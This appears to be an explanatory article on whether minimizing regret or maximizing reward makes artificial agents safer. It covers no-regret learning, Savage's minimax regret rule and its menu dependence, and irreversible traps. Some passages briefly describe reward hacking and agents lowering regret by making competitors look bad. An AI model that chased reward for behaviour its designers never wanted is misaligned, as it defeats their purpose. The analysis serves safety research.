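# Minimizing Regret or Maximizing Reward: Which Objective Makes Agents Safer?

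## What regret is and when minimizing it differs from maximizing reward

In decision theory and machine learning, regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by following some alternative. An agent has a regret of 5 if the alternative would have earned 5 more. Designers of artificial agents usually aim for high reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. They can aim for low regret instead, and mathematicians and economists have studied rules and algorithms that do this since the 1950s.

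It is hard to say in general whether the second aim makes agents safer, because "safer" covers several properties that need not occur together. A cautious agent avoids gambles that could end very badly. A non-exploitative agent doesn't take advantage of other agents, for instance by overcharging customers, or of flaws in its own reward that let it score highly while failing at what its designer wanted (reward hacking). An agent resists manipulation if someone who controls what it experiences can't lead it into behaviour that serves them. A cautious agent may be easy to manipulate, and an agent that nobody can manipulate may still overcharge its customers.

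Regret also depends heavily on the alternative the agent is compared with, which researchers call the comparator. The same agent can have no regret against one comparator and a lot against another.

### The definitions

Reward maximization starts from a distribution of situations. Write $\theta$ for a situation, $\Lambda$ for the distribution, and $V(\pi;\theta)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ (a rule for what to do, given what the agent observes) can expect in situation $\theta$. A reward maximizer picks the policy with the highest average over the distribution:

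$$V(\pi;\Lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\, V(\pi;\theta).$$

External regret, the standard notion in the theory of online learning, needs no distribution. A learner chooses one of $k$ actions in each of $n$ rounds, and $u_t(a)$, a number between 0 and $h$, is what action $a$ pays in round $t$. If $a_t$ is the action that the learner chose, its external regret per round is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{n} u_t(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} u_t(a_t)\right).$$

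The first sum is what the learner would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review of the field, Hartline (2026) says that a learner has vanishing regret if its average regret per round goes to zero on every possible sequence of payoffs. The usual name, "no-regret learner", is a little misleading because total regret can keep growing forever, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

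Regret compares an algorithm with a single action rather than the best possible sequence of actions because no algorithm can guarantee low regret against the best sequence. *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* motivates regret with a client who buys a sophisticated algorithm and later complains that some simple policy would have done better. If the client could choose any policy for the comparison, no algorithm could avoid the complaint. Suppose that in each round every action has a loss of 1 except the one the algorithm was least likely to choose, which has a loss of 0. With $N$ actions, the algorithm then loses at least $1 - 1/N$ per round on average, while the best sequence of actions loses nothing.

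Swap regret is the most an agent could have gained by replacing every play of one action with another, where each action can have a different replacement. Blum and Mansour give the example of an investor who should have bought Microsoft every time they bought IBM. Suppose the investor held IBM for 50 days and gold for another 50, and Microsoft would have paid 1 more per day on the IBM days and 1 less per day on the gold days. Holding Microsoft throughout would have gained nothing overall, so external regret against Microsoft is zero, but replacing only IBM with Microsoft would have gained 50.

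Policy regret accounts for how others would have reacted if the agent had behaved differently. In *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, de Farias and Megiddo use the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player always scores more in a given round by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent's opponent plays Tit-for-Tat, cooperating first and then copying the agent's last move. Suppose each player scores 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator scores 5. An agent that defects for 100 rounds scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the rest, for a total of 104. Defecting was the best reply to every move the opponent actually made, so external regret is zero. Cooperating in every round would have scored 300, so policy regret is 196.

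Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret across situations is smallest. A farmer can plant rice, which pays 10 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, or millet, which pays 7 either way. The largest possible regret is 7 for rice, in a dry year, and 3 for millet, in a wet year, so a farmer following the rule plants millet.

### Where the two objectives coincide

If the farmer has a forecast that the year will be wet with probability 0.9, rice has an expected reward of 9 and millet has one of 7. The expected regret is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 for rice and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for millet. A farmer who knew the weather in advance would earn 9.7 on average, and each crop's expected regret is 9.7 minus its expected reward. The crop with the higher expected reward, rice, therefore also has the lower expected regret.

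This holds generally. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state it for policies that can observe which situation they are in:

$$G(\pi;\Lambda) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda) - V(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $G$ is expected regret. The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, so whichever policy makes $V$ largest makes $G$ smallest. If the policy cannot observe the situation, the constant becomes the average of the best reward available in each situation, as in the farmer's 9.7, and the ranking of policies stays the same. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) makes the same observation about expected costs.

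An agent that minimizes expected regret under one fixed distribution also maximizes expected reward under that distribution, so it will be exactly as cautious, exploitative and manipulable as a reward maximizer.

Minimizing regret does not in itself protect against reward hacking, because every kind of regret above is a difference between two sums of the same reward. If an agent can earn reward for something its designer never wanted, passing up that reward counts as regret, so minimizing regret pushes the agent towards the unwanted behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward signal is reliable in the rare situations that matter for their results, and they note that in practice it may be wrong in those same situations.

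### Taking the worst case

Minimizing regret differs from maximizing expected reward when regret is measured by its maximum over situations instead of its average. The farmer with the forecast plants rice to maximize expected reward and millet to minimize the largest regret. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, a designer usually does not know the true environment. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore defines a policy's maximum regret as its worst shortfall across a class of candidate environments, and a minimax optimal policy as one that minimizes that maximum.

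Minimax regret cannot always be interpreted as maximizing expected reward with more pessimistic beliefs. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* constructs a choice with several scenarios in which no assignment of probabilities would lead an expected-cost minimizer to the minimax-regret option. The interpretation does work for the farmer, since millet also maximizes expected reward whenever the chance of a wet year is below 0.7.

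*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) gives a sharper example. One policy earns 75 in every situation and always succeeds at the task. Five other policies earn 80 on average, whatever the probabilities of the situations, so at least one of them always has a higher expected reward than the reliable policy. A reward maximizer therefore never picks the policy that always succeeds, but minimax regret does. The paper proves that if success and failure are far enough apart in reward, and some policy can ensure success everywhere, then every minimax-regret policy succeeds everywhere. The two rules can sometimes agree, however. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* credits Shapiro and Kleywegt with conditions under which a minimax solution also minimizes expected cost for suitably chosen probabilities.

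### Demanding a guarantee on every sequence

If the sequence of payoffs is fixed in advance, the best single action earns a fixed amount, so minimizing external regret is again the same as maximizing reward. The two objectives differ because a no-regret learner must keep its regret low on every sequence, including those chosen by an adversary who knows its algorithm.

The obvious way to learn is to play whichever action has earned the most so far. Theorists call this follow-the-leader, and Hartline notes that it is optimal when the payoffs of each round come independently from the same unknown distribution. Against an adversary it collapses. In Hartline's example the learner starts with action 1, and the payoffs of rounds 2 and 3 then repeat for ever:

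| Round | Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays | Learner plays | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1/2 | action 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | action 2 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | action 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0 | action 2 | 0 |

After round 1, action 2 leads by 1/2, so the learner switches to it, but action 2 gives zero reward in round 2. After round 2, action 1 leads 1 to 1/2, so the learner switches back, and action 1 gives zero reward in round 3. This pattern continues, so the learner never receives any reward, while sticking with either action would have yielded about $n/2$ over $n$ rounds. Its regret therefore stays at about 1/2 per round.

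More sophisticated rules do not help if they are deterministic. With two actions, an adversary who can predict the learner's next action can set its payoff to 0 and the other action's to 1 in every round, so the learner earns nothing. Over $n$ rounds, at least one action goes unchosen half the time or more and would have earned at least $n/2$, so the regret is at least 1/2 per round. The bound grows with the number of actions, and Blum and Mansour's version of the argument gives a regret of at least $1 - 1/N$ per round for $N$ actions.

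The way out is to randomize, and the best-known method is exponential weights (also called Hedge or multiplicative weights). Each action carries a weight, which starts at 1. When an action would have paid $u$, the learner multiplies its weight by $(1+\epsilon)^{u/h}$, where $\epsilon$ is a learning rate, whether or not it played that action. It then picks each action with a probability proportional to its weight. Hartline works through four rounds with $\epsilon = 1$ and $h = 1$, so that a payoff of 1 doubles a weight:

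| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of action 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff of action 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of action 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Weight of action 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability of action 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| Expected payoff | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |

In round 1 the weights are equal, so the learner chooses each action with probability 1/2. Action 1 earns the reward, its weight doubles to 2, and the learner plays it with probability 2/3 in round 2. Action 1 earns the reward again, and the probability rises to 4/5. In round 3 the rewards switch to action 2, so the learner's expected reward is only 1/5. Its expected total over four rounds is 1.7. Playing either action in every round would have earned 2, so the regret is 0.3, or 0.075 per round.

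On the table that ruined follow-the-leader, the same algorithm with $\epsilon = 1$ earns about 0.41 per round after the first, against 0.5 for a fixed action. That remaining gap of about 0.09 would persist if $\epsilon$ stayed at 1. A smaller $\epsilon$ makes the learner steadier and also slower to pick up a good action. Hartline's bound puts both effects in one line: the expected payoff is at least $(1-\epsilon)$ times that of the best fixed action, minus $(h/\epsilon)\ln k$. Setting $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln k / n}$ balances the two losses and gives

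$$\text{expected regret per round} \;\le\; 2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}.$$

With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 0.017 per round, or roughly 167 in total. With a thousand actions, the per-round bound rises only to about 0.053, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of actions. Halving the per-round bound takes four times as many rounds.

Blum and Mansour prove a version for losses by tracking the sum of all the weights. In each round, this total shrinks by a fraction proportional to the learner's expected loss, so a learner that keeps losing drives it towards zero. But the total can't fall below the weight of the best action, which shrinks only when that action loses. The learner's losses therefore can't greatly exceed the best action's.

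Blum and Mansour also show that no learner can do much better. If a fair coin decides in each of $n$ rounds which of two actions loses, every learner loses half the time on average, but by luck alone one action will look better in hindsight by an amount of order $\sqrt{n}$. The guarantee is weakest early on. With 1,024 actions and nine rounds, their construction gives any learner 4.5 expected losses, while some action has none.

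So far the learner has seen the payoff every action would have given. Real agents mostly see only the payoff of the action they took, a setting known as the multi-armed bandit. Hartline shows how to adapt exponential weights to it. The learner divides the payoff it observed by the probability with which it chose that action, and enters zero for all the others, which gives estimates that are right on average. To keep the estimates from becoming too large, it must also play every action with some minimum probability. Regret per round still vanishes, and the best bound Hartline quotes for this family of algorithms, $2.63h\sqrt{k\ln k/n}$, gives about 0.031 per round in the example above. But the method requires trying every action occasionally, including the bad ones, which is awkward for an agent that is supposed to be cautious.

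### Ignoring or including other players' reactions

The external-regret comparator takes the payoffs of each round as they were. If those payoffs depend on what the learner did earlier, the comparison becomes strange. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, who introduced the term policy regret, describe it as a situation in which the opponent reacts to the learner's real moves while the learner somehow secretly plays other ones. If $u_t$ may depend on the whole history of play, the two comparators are

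$$\text{external: } \max_a \sum_{t} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a), \qquad \text{policy: } \max_a \sum_{t} u_t(a,\dots,a).$$

External regret compares the learner with an alternative action, given the learner's own past actions, so the learner can lower its regret by making the alternative do worse. Arora and colleagues imagine an action to which the opponent always responds by giving every option the maximum loss in the next round. A learner that repeats this action loses in every round, but its regret stops growing because, given the history, any alternative would lose too. In their words, the learner is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad." This is a concern for safety because an agent can wreck its surroundings and still have low external regret.

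*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives a stronger example, in which low external regret and low policy regret are incompatible. The payoff depends on the last three actions. Repeating the same action a third time earns 1/2, switching after two identical actions earns 1, and any action after two different ones earns 0. Repeating one action forever earns 1/2 per round, the best possible long-run average. But in every round a switch would have earned 1, so external regret grows by 1/2 per round. An agent can keep external regret low only by earning almost nothing. A reward maximizer that understood the environment would therefore accept the steady 1/2, while a strict minimizer of external regret would give it up.

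Policy regret has the more sensible comparator, but no algorithm can guarantee that it vanishes against every opponent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an opponent who looks only at the learner's first move. If the learner opens with a certain action, its loss is 1 in every later round; otherwise its loss is always 0. A learner that picks its first move at random from two actions therefore has an expected loss of about half the maximum, and nothing it does later can reduce that. Its external regret is still zero, because after the first move all actions have the same loss. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of past rounds, the learner can keep policy regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds. It does this by holding each action for a block longer than that memory and feeding the block's average loss to an ordinary no-regret algorithm.

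How much weight these examples deserve depends on the other player, and the opponents in them pursue no interest of their own. The 2018 paper also shows that when two players in a repeated game both use no-regret algorithms that react smoothly to recent moves, such as exponential weights, both end up with low policy regret as well. The Tit-for-Tat player in the Prisoner's Dilemma reacts sharply to the last move, so minimizing regret still conflicts with maximizing reward in that example.

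### Repeated games and the equilibria that learners reach

A repeated game is a one-shot game that the same players play many times. In each round, the other players' moves determine how much each of a player's possible actions would earn. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to turn games into learning problems for language models. A best response is the action that earns the most given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, all players randomize independently and play best responses. Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, so Hartline argues that simple learners cannot be expected to find one quickly. They instead reach a looser pattern in which the players' actions may be correlated.

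Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria can both be described using a mediator who draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately recommends to each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best to follow the recommendation after hearing it. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing the recommendation. The coarse version is a weaker condition because a player who commits in advance cannot use the information in the recommendation.

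Hartline's example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and each gets −6 for a tie. Suppose a mediator picks evenly among the six pairs of moves that are not ties and tells each player their own move. A player told to play paper knows that the other has rock or scissors with equal chance. Following the advice earns 0 on average, while switching to rock earns −2.5 and switching to scissors earns −3.5. The same holds for the other moves by symmetry, so this is a correlated equilibrium. If the mediator instead picks evenly between only two pairs, scissors against paper and paper against scissors, following still earns 0 on average. Committing in advance to rock, paper or scissors earns 0, −3.5 or −2.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play paper knows that the other has scissors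 and would win by switching to rock.

If the mediator picks a past round of a repeated game at random and recommends to each player the action they took in it, the recommendations form a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has external regret, and a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has swap regret. In each case, the regret condition and the equilibrium condition are the same set of inequalities. A player whose record consists of the two-pair pattern has zero external regret but a swap regret of 1 per round, because replacing paper with rock turns a loss into a win in half the rounds.

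These results apply to the whole history of play, not to any given moment. If two players in the game above start from rock against scissors and take turns best-responding to each other, they cycle through the six non-tied pairs forever. Neither player settles on a strategy, but their overall frequencies match the correlated equilibrium.

Blum and Mansour show that in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, a learner with low external regret gets an average result at worst slightly below the value of the game, the amount it could have secured by playing optimally. Low external regret protects a learner less in other games. An action is dominated if some alternative does better whatever the other players do. Low external regret does not by itself stop a learner from playing dominated actions, though exponential weights avoids them. Low swap regret always stops this. If the alternative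 is better by at least $\delta$ in every case, a learner with swap regret $r$ per round can play dominated actions in at most a fraction $r/\delta$ of the rounds.

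## Caution in a single choice under the minimax regret rule

Online learning guarantees concern averages over many rounds, but an agent may face a dangerous decision only once. Statisticians developed minimax regret for one-off decisions in which someone must act without knowing the true state of the world or having probabilities they trust.

The minimax regret rule began as a correction to an earlier rule from Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory. Wald had proposed choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Chernoff (2014), in *A career in statistics*, recalls that students at Columbia wondered why Wald put this forward so tentatively. The statistician Leonard Savage then pointed out that in all of Wald's examples the "loss" was really a shortfall from the best anyone could have done in the true state. In 1951 Savage proposed minimizing the largest such shortfall.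 Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, avoids calling this shortfall "regret", partly because the word suggests that the person eventually finds out what they missed, which the rule doesn't require.

### Three rules for one decision

A reward maximizer ranks options by expected value, which requires probabilities. Maximin, Wald's rule, and minimax regret do without them. In the notation of Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, where $w(c,s)$ is what option $c$ pays in state $s$, these two rules are

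$$\text{maximin: } \max_c \min_s w(c,s),$$

$$\text{minimax regret: } \min_c \max_s \left[\max_d w(d,s) - w(c,s)\right].$$

People sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes. Maximin judges an option by its worst payoff, while minimax regret judges it by its worst shortfall from the best payoff achievable in each state. The two rules agree if that best payoff is the same in every state, because regret is then a constant minus the payoff.

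### A mild gamble and a disastrous one

Suppose option A pays 3 for certain, while option B pays 10 in state 1 and nothing in state 2.

| Option | Pays in state 1 | Pays in state 2 | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Minimax regret picks B, whose worst payoff is 0. Maximin picks A, whose worst payoff is 3. If state 1 has a probability of only 0.1, B is worth 1 on average, so expected value also picks A, and minimax regret is the least cautious of the three rules.

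Now make B's bad outcome a disaster and leave everything else as it was.

| Option | Pays in state 1 | Pays in state 2 | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 10 | −100 | 0 | 103 | 103 |

Minimax regret and maximin now both pick A. If the disaster has a probability of 0.01, B is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 on average, so a reward maximizer picks B.

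A little algebra explains both results. Let the safe option pay $a$, and let the gamble pay $U$ at best and $L$ at worst, with $a$ in between. The safe option's largest regret is $U-a$ and the gamble's is $a-L$, so the rule picks the gamble when

$$U-a > a-L, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{U+L}{2} > a.$$

The midpoint of B's payoffs is 5 for the mild gamble, which is more than 3, and −45 for the disastrous one. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives the same result for a planner who knows how well a current policy works but has only upper and lower bounds on how well a new one would work. A planner who minimizes maximum regret acts like someone who expects the new policy to perform at the midpoint of those bounds. A maximin planner keeps the current policy whatever the evidence shows, because the lower bound here is always below what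 the current policy achieves.

When the choice is between a safe option and a gamble with two possible states, a regret minimizer acts as if the states were equally likely. It is therefore more cautious than a reward maximizer if the probability of the bad state is below one half, and bolder if it is above one half. Most disasters that worry designers are improbable, so the extra caution is a point in the rule's favour.

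This protection is limited, because a large enough prize outweighs any finite loss, even a catastrophic one. If B pays 110 or −100, the midpoint is 5, so the regret minimizer takes the gamble. It does so even if the disaster has a probability of 0.9, which makes B worth −79 on average. The single figure of −100 also leaves out the harm an irreversible mistake does to everything the agent might have done later.

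### Why not simply use maximin?

A designer who cares only about avoiding disasters might prefer maximin, which rejects both gambles above. Savage objects that maximin ignores evidence. In his example, a person about to use a ladder realizes that it may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one has a payoff of −1 whatever the ladder's condition. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective and causes an injury. Under maximin, the person should throw the ladder away even if tests suggest that it is sound.

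Suppose a free test gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether the ladder is sound or defective. Someone who follows the test and has a defective ladder gets −1 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05, or −1.45 on average. Discarding the ladder guarantees −1, so someone using maximin discards it whatever the test result. Under minimax regret, following the test is better than always discarding. Using a defective ladder has a regret of 9 and discarding a sound one has a regret of 2, so the largest regret from always discarding is 2. Following the test has an expected regret of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 if it is sound, so its largest expected regret is 0.45.

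Medical trials have the same structure. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) computes the regret of a treatment rule as the probability of choosing the wrong treatment times the welfare lost by doing so. More data lower that probability. The paper calls maximin "intentionally ultra-conservative". According to Manski, in common trials that split patients evenly, the minimax-regret choice is close to picking the treatment with the better average outcome, while maximin ignores the trial data.

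Unavoidable losses can also change maximin's choice. If a tax subtracts 20 from both options' payoffs in state 1 of the mild gamble, A pays −17 or 3 and B pays −10 or 0, so maximin switches from A to B. The tax changes neither the regrets nor the difference between the two expected values. An agent that minimizes regret considers only the part of the outcome that its choice affects.

### Randomizing brings back some of the danger

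So far the agent has had to pick one option outright. Savage follows Wald in assuming that a person can also choose by flipping a coin or using a table of random numbers. Randomizing never helps a reward maximizer, because the average of several expected values can't be higher than the highest of them. It can help a regret minimizer, because A and B have their largest regrets in different states and a mixture averages their regrets in each state.

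Suppose the agent faces the disastrous gamble and takes B with probability $q$. Its expected regret is $7(1-q)$ in state 1 and $103q$ in state 2. Raising $q$ lowers the first amount and raises the second, so the larger of them is smallest when they are equal:

$$7(1-q) = 103q, \qquad q = \frac{7}{110} \approx 0.064.$$

The agent therefore takes the disastrous gamble about 6% of the time, exposing itself to a loss of 100. This lowers its largest expected regret only slightly, from 7 to 6.55. With the mild gamble, the same calculation gives $q = 0.7$.

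Making the disaster worse reduces $q$ but never brings it to zero. If B's bad outcome is a loss of $D$, $q$ is $7/(10+D)$, or about seven in a million when $D$ is a million. The expected regret in the bad state rises slowly towards 7 as $D$ grows, because the loss grows slightly faster than $q$ shrinks.

The figure of 6.55 is also an average over the agent's random draws. If the agent draws B, it takes the gamble, and its regret in state 2 is 103. The draws would average out only if the decision were repeated. A designer who wants the caution of the unrandomized rule should forbid the agent to randomize in decisions like this one.

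Savage gives an example in which randomizing looks silly for another reason. Someone offers an even-money bet of five dollars that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it have equal maximum regrets, so following the rule means flipping a fair coin. Savage expected readers to regard a bet against obsolescence as a very sound investment. The rule gives no weight to that opinion because nobody has expressed it as an observation with known error rates.

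### When the worst case deserves so much weight

Savage did not think anyone could defend the rule categorically, but he described circumstances in which it seems acceptable. The largest regret it permits should be small compared with the regret that other serious options risk, in states that common sense doesn't dismiss as nearly incredible. A person can then answer any rival proposal by pointing out that their own choice can't fall short by more than a tolerable amount, while the rival's might. The disastrous gamble meets this condition well, because the rule limits regret to 7 and the alternative risks 103. The mild gamble meets it much less well, because the figures are 3 and 7.

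Guarding against the worst case can also lose more than it gains. Savage discusses an example due to Herman Rubin, in which a person estimates a coin's chance of heads and the loss is the squared error. The obvious estimate is the share of heads observed. The minimax-regret estimate moves that share towards one half by a fraction $1/(1+\sqrt{n})$ of the distance, where $n$ is the number of tosses. With 10,000 tosses, this lowers the largest expected loss by about 2%. But the adjusted estimate has a lower expected loss only if the true chance of heads lies between about 0.43 and 0.57. If the true chance is 0.8, its expected loss is about 53% higher than that of the obvious estimate. Someone with no particular reason to expect a nearly fair coin would use the obvious estimate.

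### Unchosen options can change the choice

In the mild gamble, the rule picked B. We now add an option C that yields 0 in state 1 and 12 in state 2.

| Option | Pays in state 1 | Pays in state 2 | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The rule now picks A. The payoffs of A and B haven't changed, and the agent doesn't choose C, but adding C raises the best achievable payoff in state 2 from 3 to 12. This adds 9 to the regret of both A and B in that state. B's regret there was already 3, so it rises to 12, which is more than A's maximum regret.

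Decision theorists say that the minimax regret rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice among the others unless the new option is itself chosen. Expected value and maximin both satisfy this principle because they score each option only on its own payoffs. Chernoff, who at first accepted Savage's proposal, found an example of the violation and published it in 1954 as a very serious objection. Chernoff recalls that Savage briefly defended the rule, then gave in and suggested looking at Bruno de Finetti's work on the Bayesian approach instead. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* calls the problem "very widespread" when decision makers use regret, particularly minimax regret.

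Letting the agent randomize doesn't remove the problem. In the table above, an agent that may randomize drops A and mixes B with C, so C is no longer an unchosen option. But Savage shows that in other menus, adding an option that the agent never uses can still make it abandon every option it used before. This happens over ranges of payoffs, not just at isolated values.

### Steering an agent through its menu

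Anyone who controls which options the agent has can exploit this. Removing C from the table above makes the agent give up the certain 3 and gamble on B. Adding an option can have a worse effect. The next example adds a still more reckless option, D, to the choice involving the disastrous gamble, which the unrandomized rule rejected.

| Option | Pays in state 1 | Pays in state 2 | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
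|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 117 | 0 | 117 |
| B | 10 | −100 | 110 | 103 | 110 |
| D | 120 | −200 | 0 | 203 | 203 |

With D available, the agent chooses B, which could lose 100. D's payoff of 120 gives A a large regret in state 1, and B's regret there is slightly smaller. The person who added D could therefore change the agent's choice without the agent choosing D. If the agent can randomize, it never chooses B, but it chooses D with probability 117/320, or about 37%.

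Whoever controls the menu has some power over any agent, because they can remove its preferred option. A reward maximizer might also take D if state 2 is unlikely. Under minimax regret, though, adding a third option can reverse the agent's choice between two options that both remain available. To cause that reversal in a reward maximizer, a manipulator would have to change the maximizer's beliefs or payoffs.

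A manipulator can't always steer the agent by adding an option. *Maximin Safety* (2015) considers the decoy effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than another draws people towards that other one. Minimax regret is immune to this effect because a dominated option never raises the best achievable payoff in any state. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses the corresponding axiom, independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. If, in every state, some existing option is at least as good as every new one, adding the new options can't change which existing option the agent picks, unless it switches to a new one. To steer the agent, a manipulator therefore needs an option that the agent believes would be strictly the best in at least one state it considers possible. That is harder than adding an obviously bad option, but an implausible promise may be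 enough, since the rule doesn't weight states by probability.

### What the rule's defenders reply

Savage conceded that it would be absurd to claim that the rule selects the best available act, and compared its choices to those of a shopper who switches from chicken to duck on learning that the butcher also has goose. But he saw it as a rule of thumb for cases where nobody can say what is best. The sure-thing principle says roughly that a payoff two options share in some state shouldn't affect the choice between them. Savage pointed out that a rule that satisfies this principle and ranks all options consistently practically amounts to maximizing expected value with some set of probabilities. Maximin ranks options consistently but violates the principle, because it ranks an option that pays 1 or 0 equally with one that pays 3 or 0, although the latter is never worse.

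Savage thought menu dependence made more sense for groups. If the states stand for the opinions of different people, the rule minimizes the largest loss any member expects from the group's decision. A banquet committee about to order chicken might well compromise on duck after hearing that goose is available, because this changes what some members would be giving up.

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, rejects the objection. Manski argues that a decision maker wants to do well with the menu they actually face, not to be consistent across menus they might have faced. He notes that Chernoff gave no reason for the principle beyond finding it reasonable, and never argued that violating it leads to worse outcomes. Manski thinks the only requirement everyone should accept for decisions without probabilities is never to choose a dominated option. In the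 later paper, he adds that minimax regret meets this requirement whenever it selects a single option, and cites Amartya Sen's argument that one can't judge such axioms without considering the context of the decision. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats violations of independence as the behavioural sign that a person perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty they can't reduce to definite probabilities.

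These replies work well when the menu comes from nature or the problem itself. A doctor choosing between two treatments has no reason to care what they would have chosen from three. The replies work less well when an opponent picks the menu, because the opponent is then choosing among the menus the agent might have faced. Avoiding dominated options doesn't help much either, because the disastrous gamble is undominated in every table above. An agent steered into it has therefore met Manski's requirement.

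The steering works because the agent measures regret against the best option on the menu in each state. A designer could prevent it by fixing the best achievable payoff in each state in advance, using a list of alternatives that nobody else can alter. An option's largest regret would then not depend on what else was on offer, so adding an option could not reverse the agent's choice between two others. However, the agent would sometimes measure its regret against options it doesn't have, and it would still violate the sure-thing principle, as maximin does.

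## Regret guarantees when mistakes cannot be undone

The minimax regret rule limits what an agent can lose in a single choice. When an agent learns over many rounds, one early mistake can also ruin all the rounds that follow. The standard guarantees of online learning offer little protection against this because they only limit average regret. In the earlier example with 10,000 rounds, the bound for exponential weights allows a total regret of about 167. That is an excellent result when a unit of regret is a badly chosen advertisement, but the same bound would allow 167 fatal crashes if each crash counted as one unit.

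### Why the usual guarantees assume recovery

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes several ways theorists assume that an agent can recover from any error. Some results assume that the agent periodically returns to its starting state. Others assume that it can get from any state to any other. Still others use measures such as external regret, which compare the agent only with what it could have done from the state it had already reached, so past disasters don't count against it.

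Under these assumptions, an agent can acceptably learn by trying everything, as the bandit version of exponential weights does. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to time. Algorithms that guarantee low regret across a wide range of environments usually explore at random, and Kosoy points out that they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Entering traps is acceptable in a simulation, but not in surgery or on a spacecraft if no simulation is accurate enough to train the agent beforehand.

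### Two levers

Suppose an agent faces two levers for $T$ rounds. One pays 1 per round and the other pays 0, and the agent keeps getting the payoff of the first lever it pulls, whatever it does later. The left lever pays in one possible world and the right lever pays in the other, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in before the first pull.

If the agent pulls the left lever with probability $p$, its expected regret against the best policy is

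$$(1-p)\,T \;\text{ if the left lever pays}, \qquad p\,T \;\text{ if the right lever pays}.$$

The two amounts add up to $T$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more. Over 10,000 rounds, every agent has an expected regret of at least 5,000 in one of the two worlds. Playing longer doesn't help, because the regret per round stays at 1/2 or more. Kosoy uses a similar pair of mirrored environments to show that no algorithm can guarantee low regret in every environment. Plaut and colleagues call their version the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

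External regret understates the damage, as it did with the opponent who looks only at the learner's first move. An agent that pulls the wrong lever has a total external regret of 1, although it has missed out on a reward of $T$.

If a reward maximizer's prior (its initial probabilities for the two worlds) gives the left lever a 0.6 chance of paying, it pulls left and expects to earn $0.6T$, with a 40% chance of never earning anything. An agent that minimizes its largest expected regret flips a fair coin to choose a lever, and has a 50% chance of never earning anything. Neither agent is being cautious, because this problem has no cautious option.

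If a technician who knows which lever pays will reveal it for a fee $c$, asking guarantees $T-c$. The reward maximizer then asks if $c$ is below $0.4T$, and the regret minimizer asks if $c$ is below $0.5T$. Both ask when the fee is low, but their limits differ more when the agent is confident in its prior. Over 10,000 rounds, a reward maximizer that is 99.9% sure of the left lever would pay at most 10 for advice, while the regret minimizer would still pay up to 5,000. Paying that much protects against a mistaken prior, but it wastes a lot of money if the prior is right.

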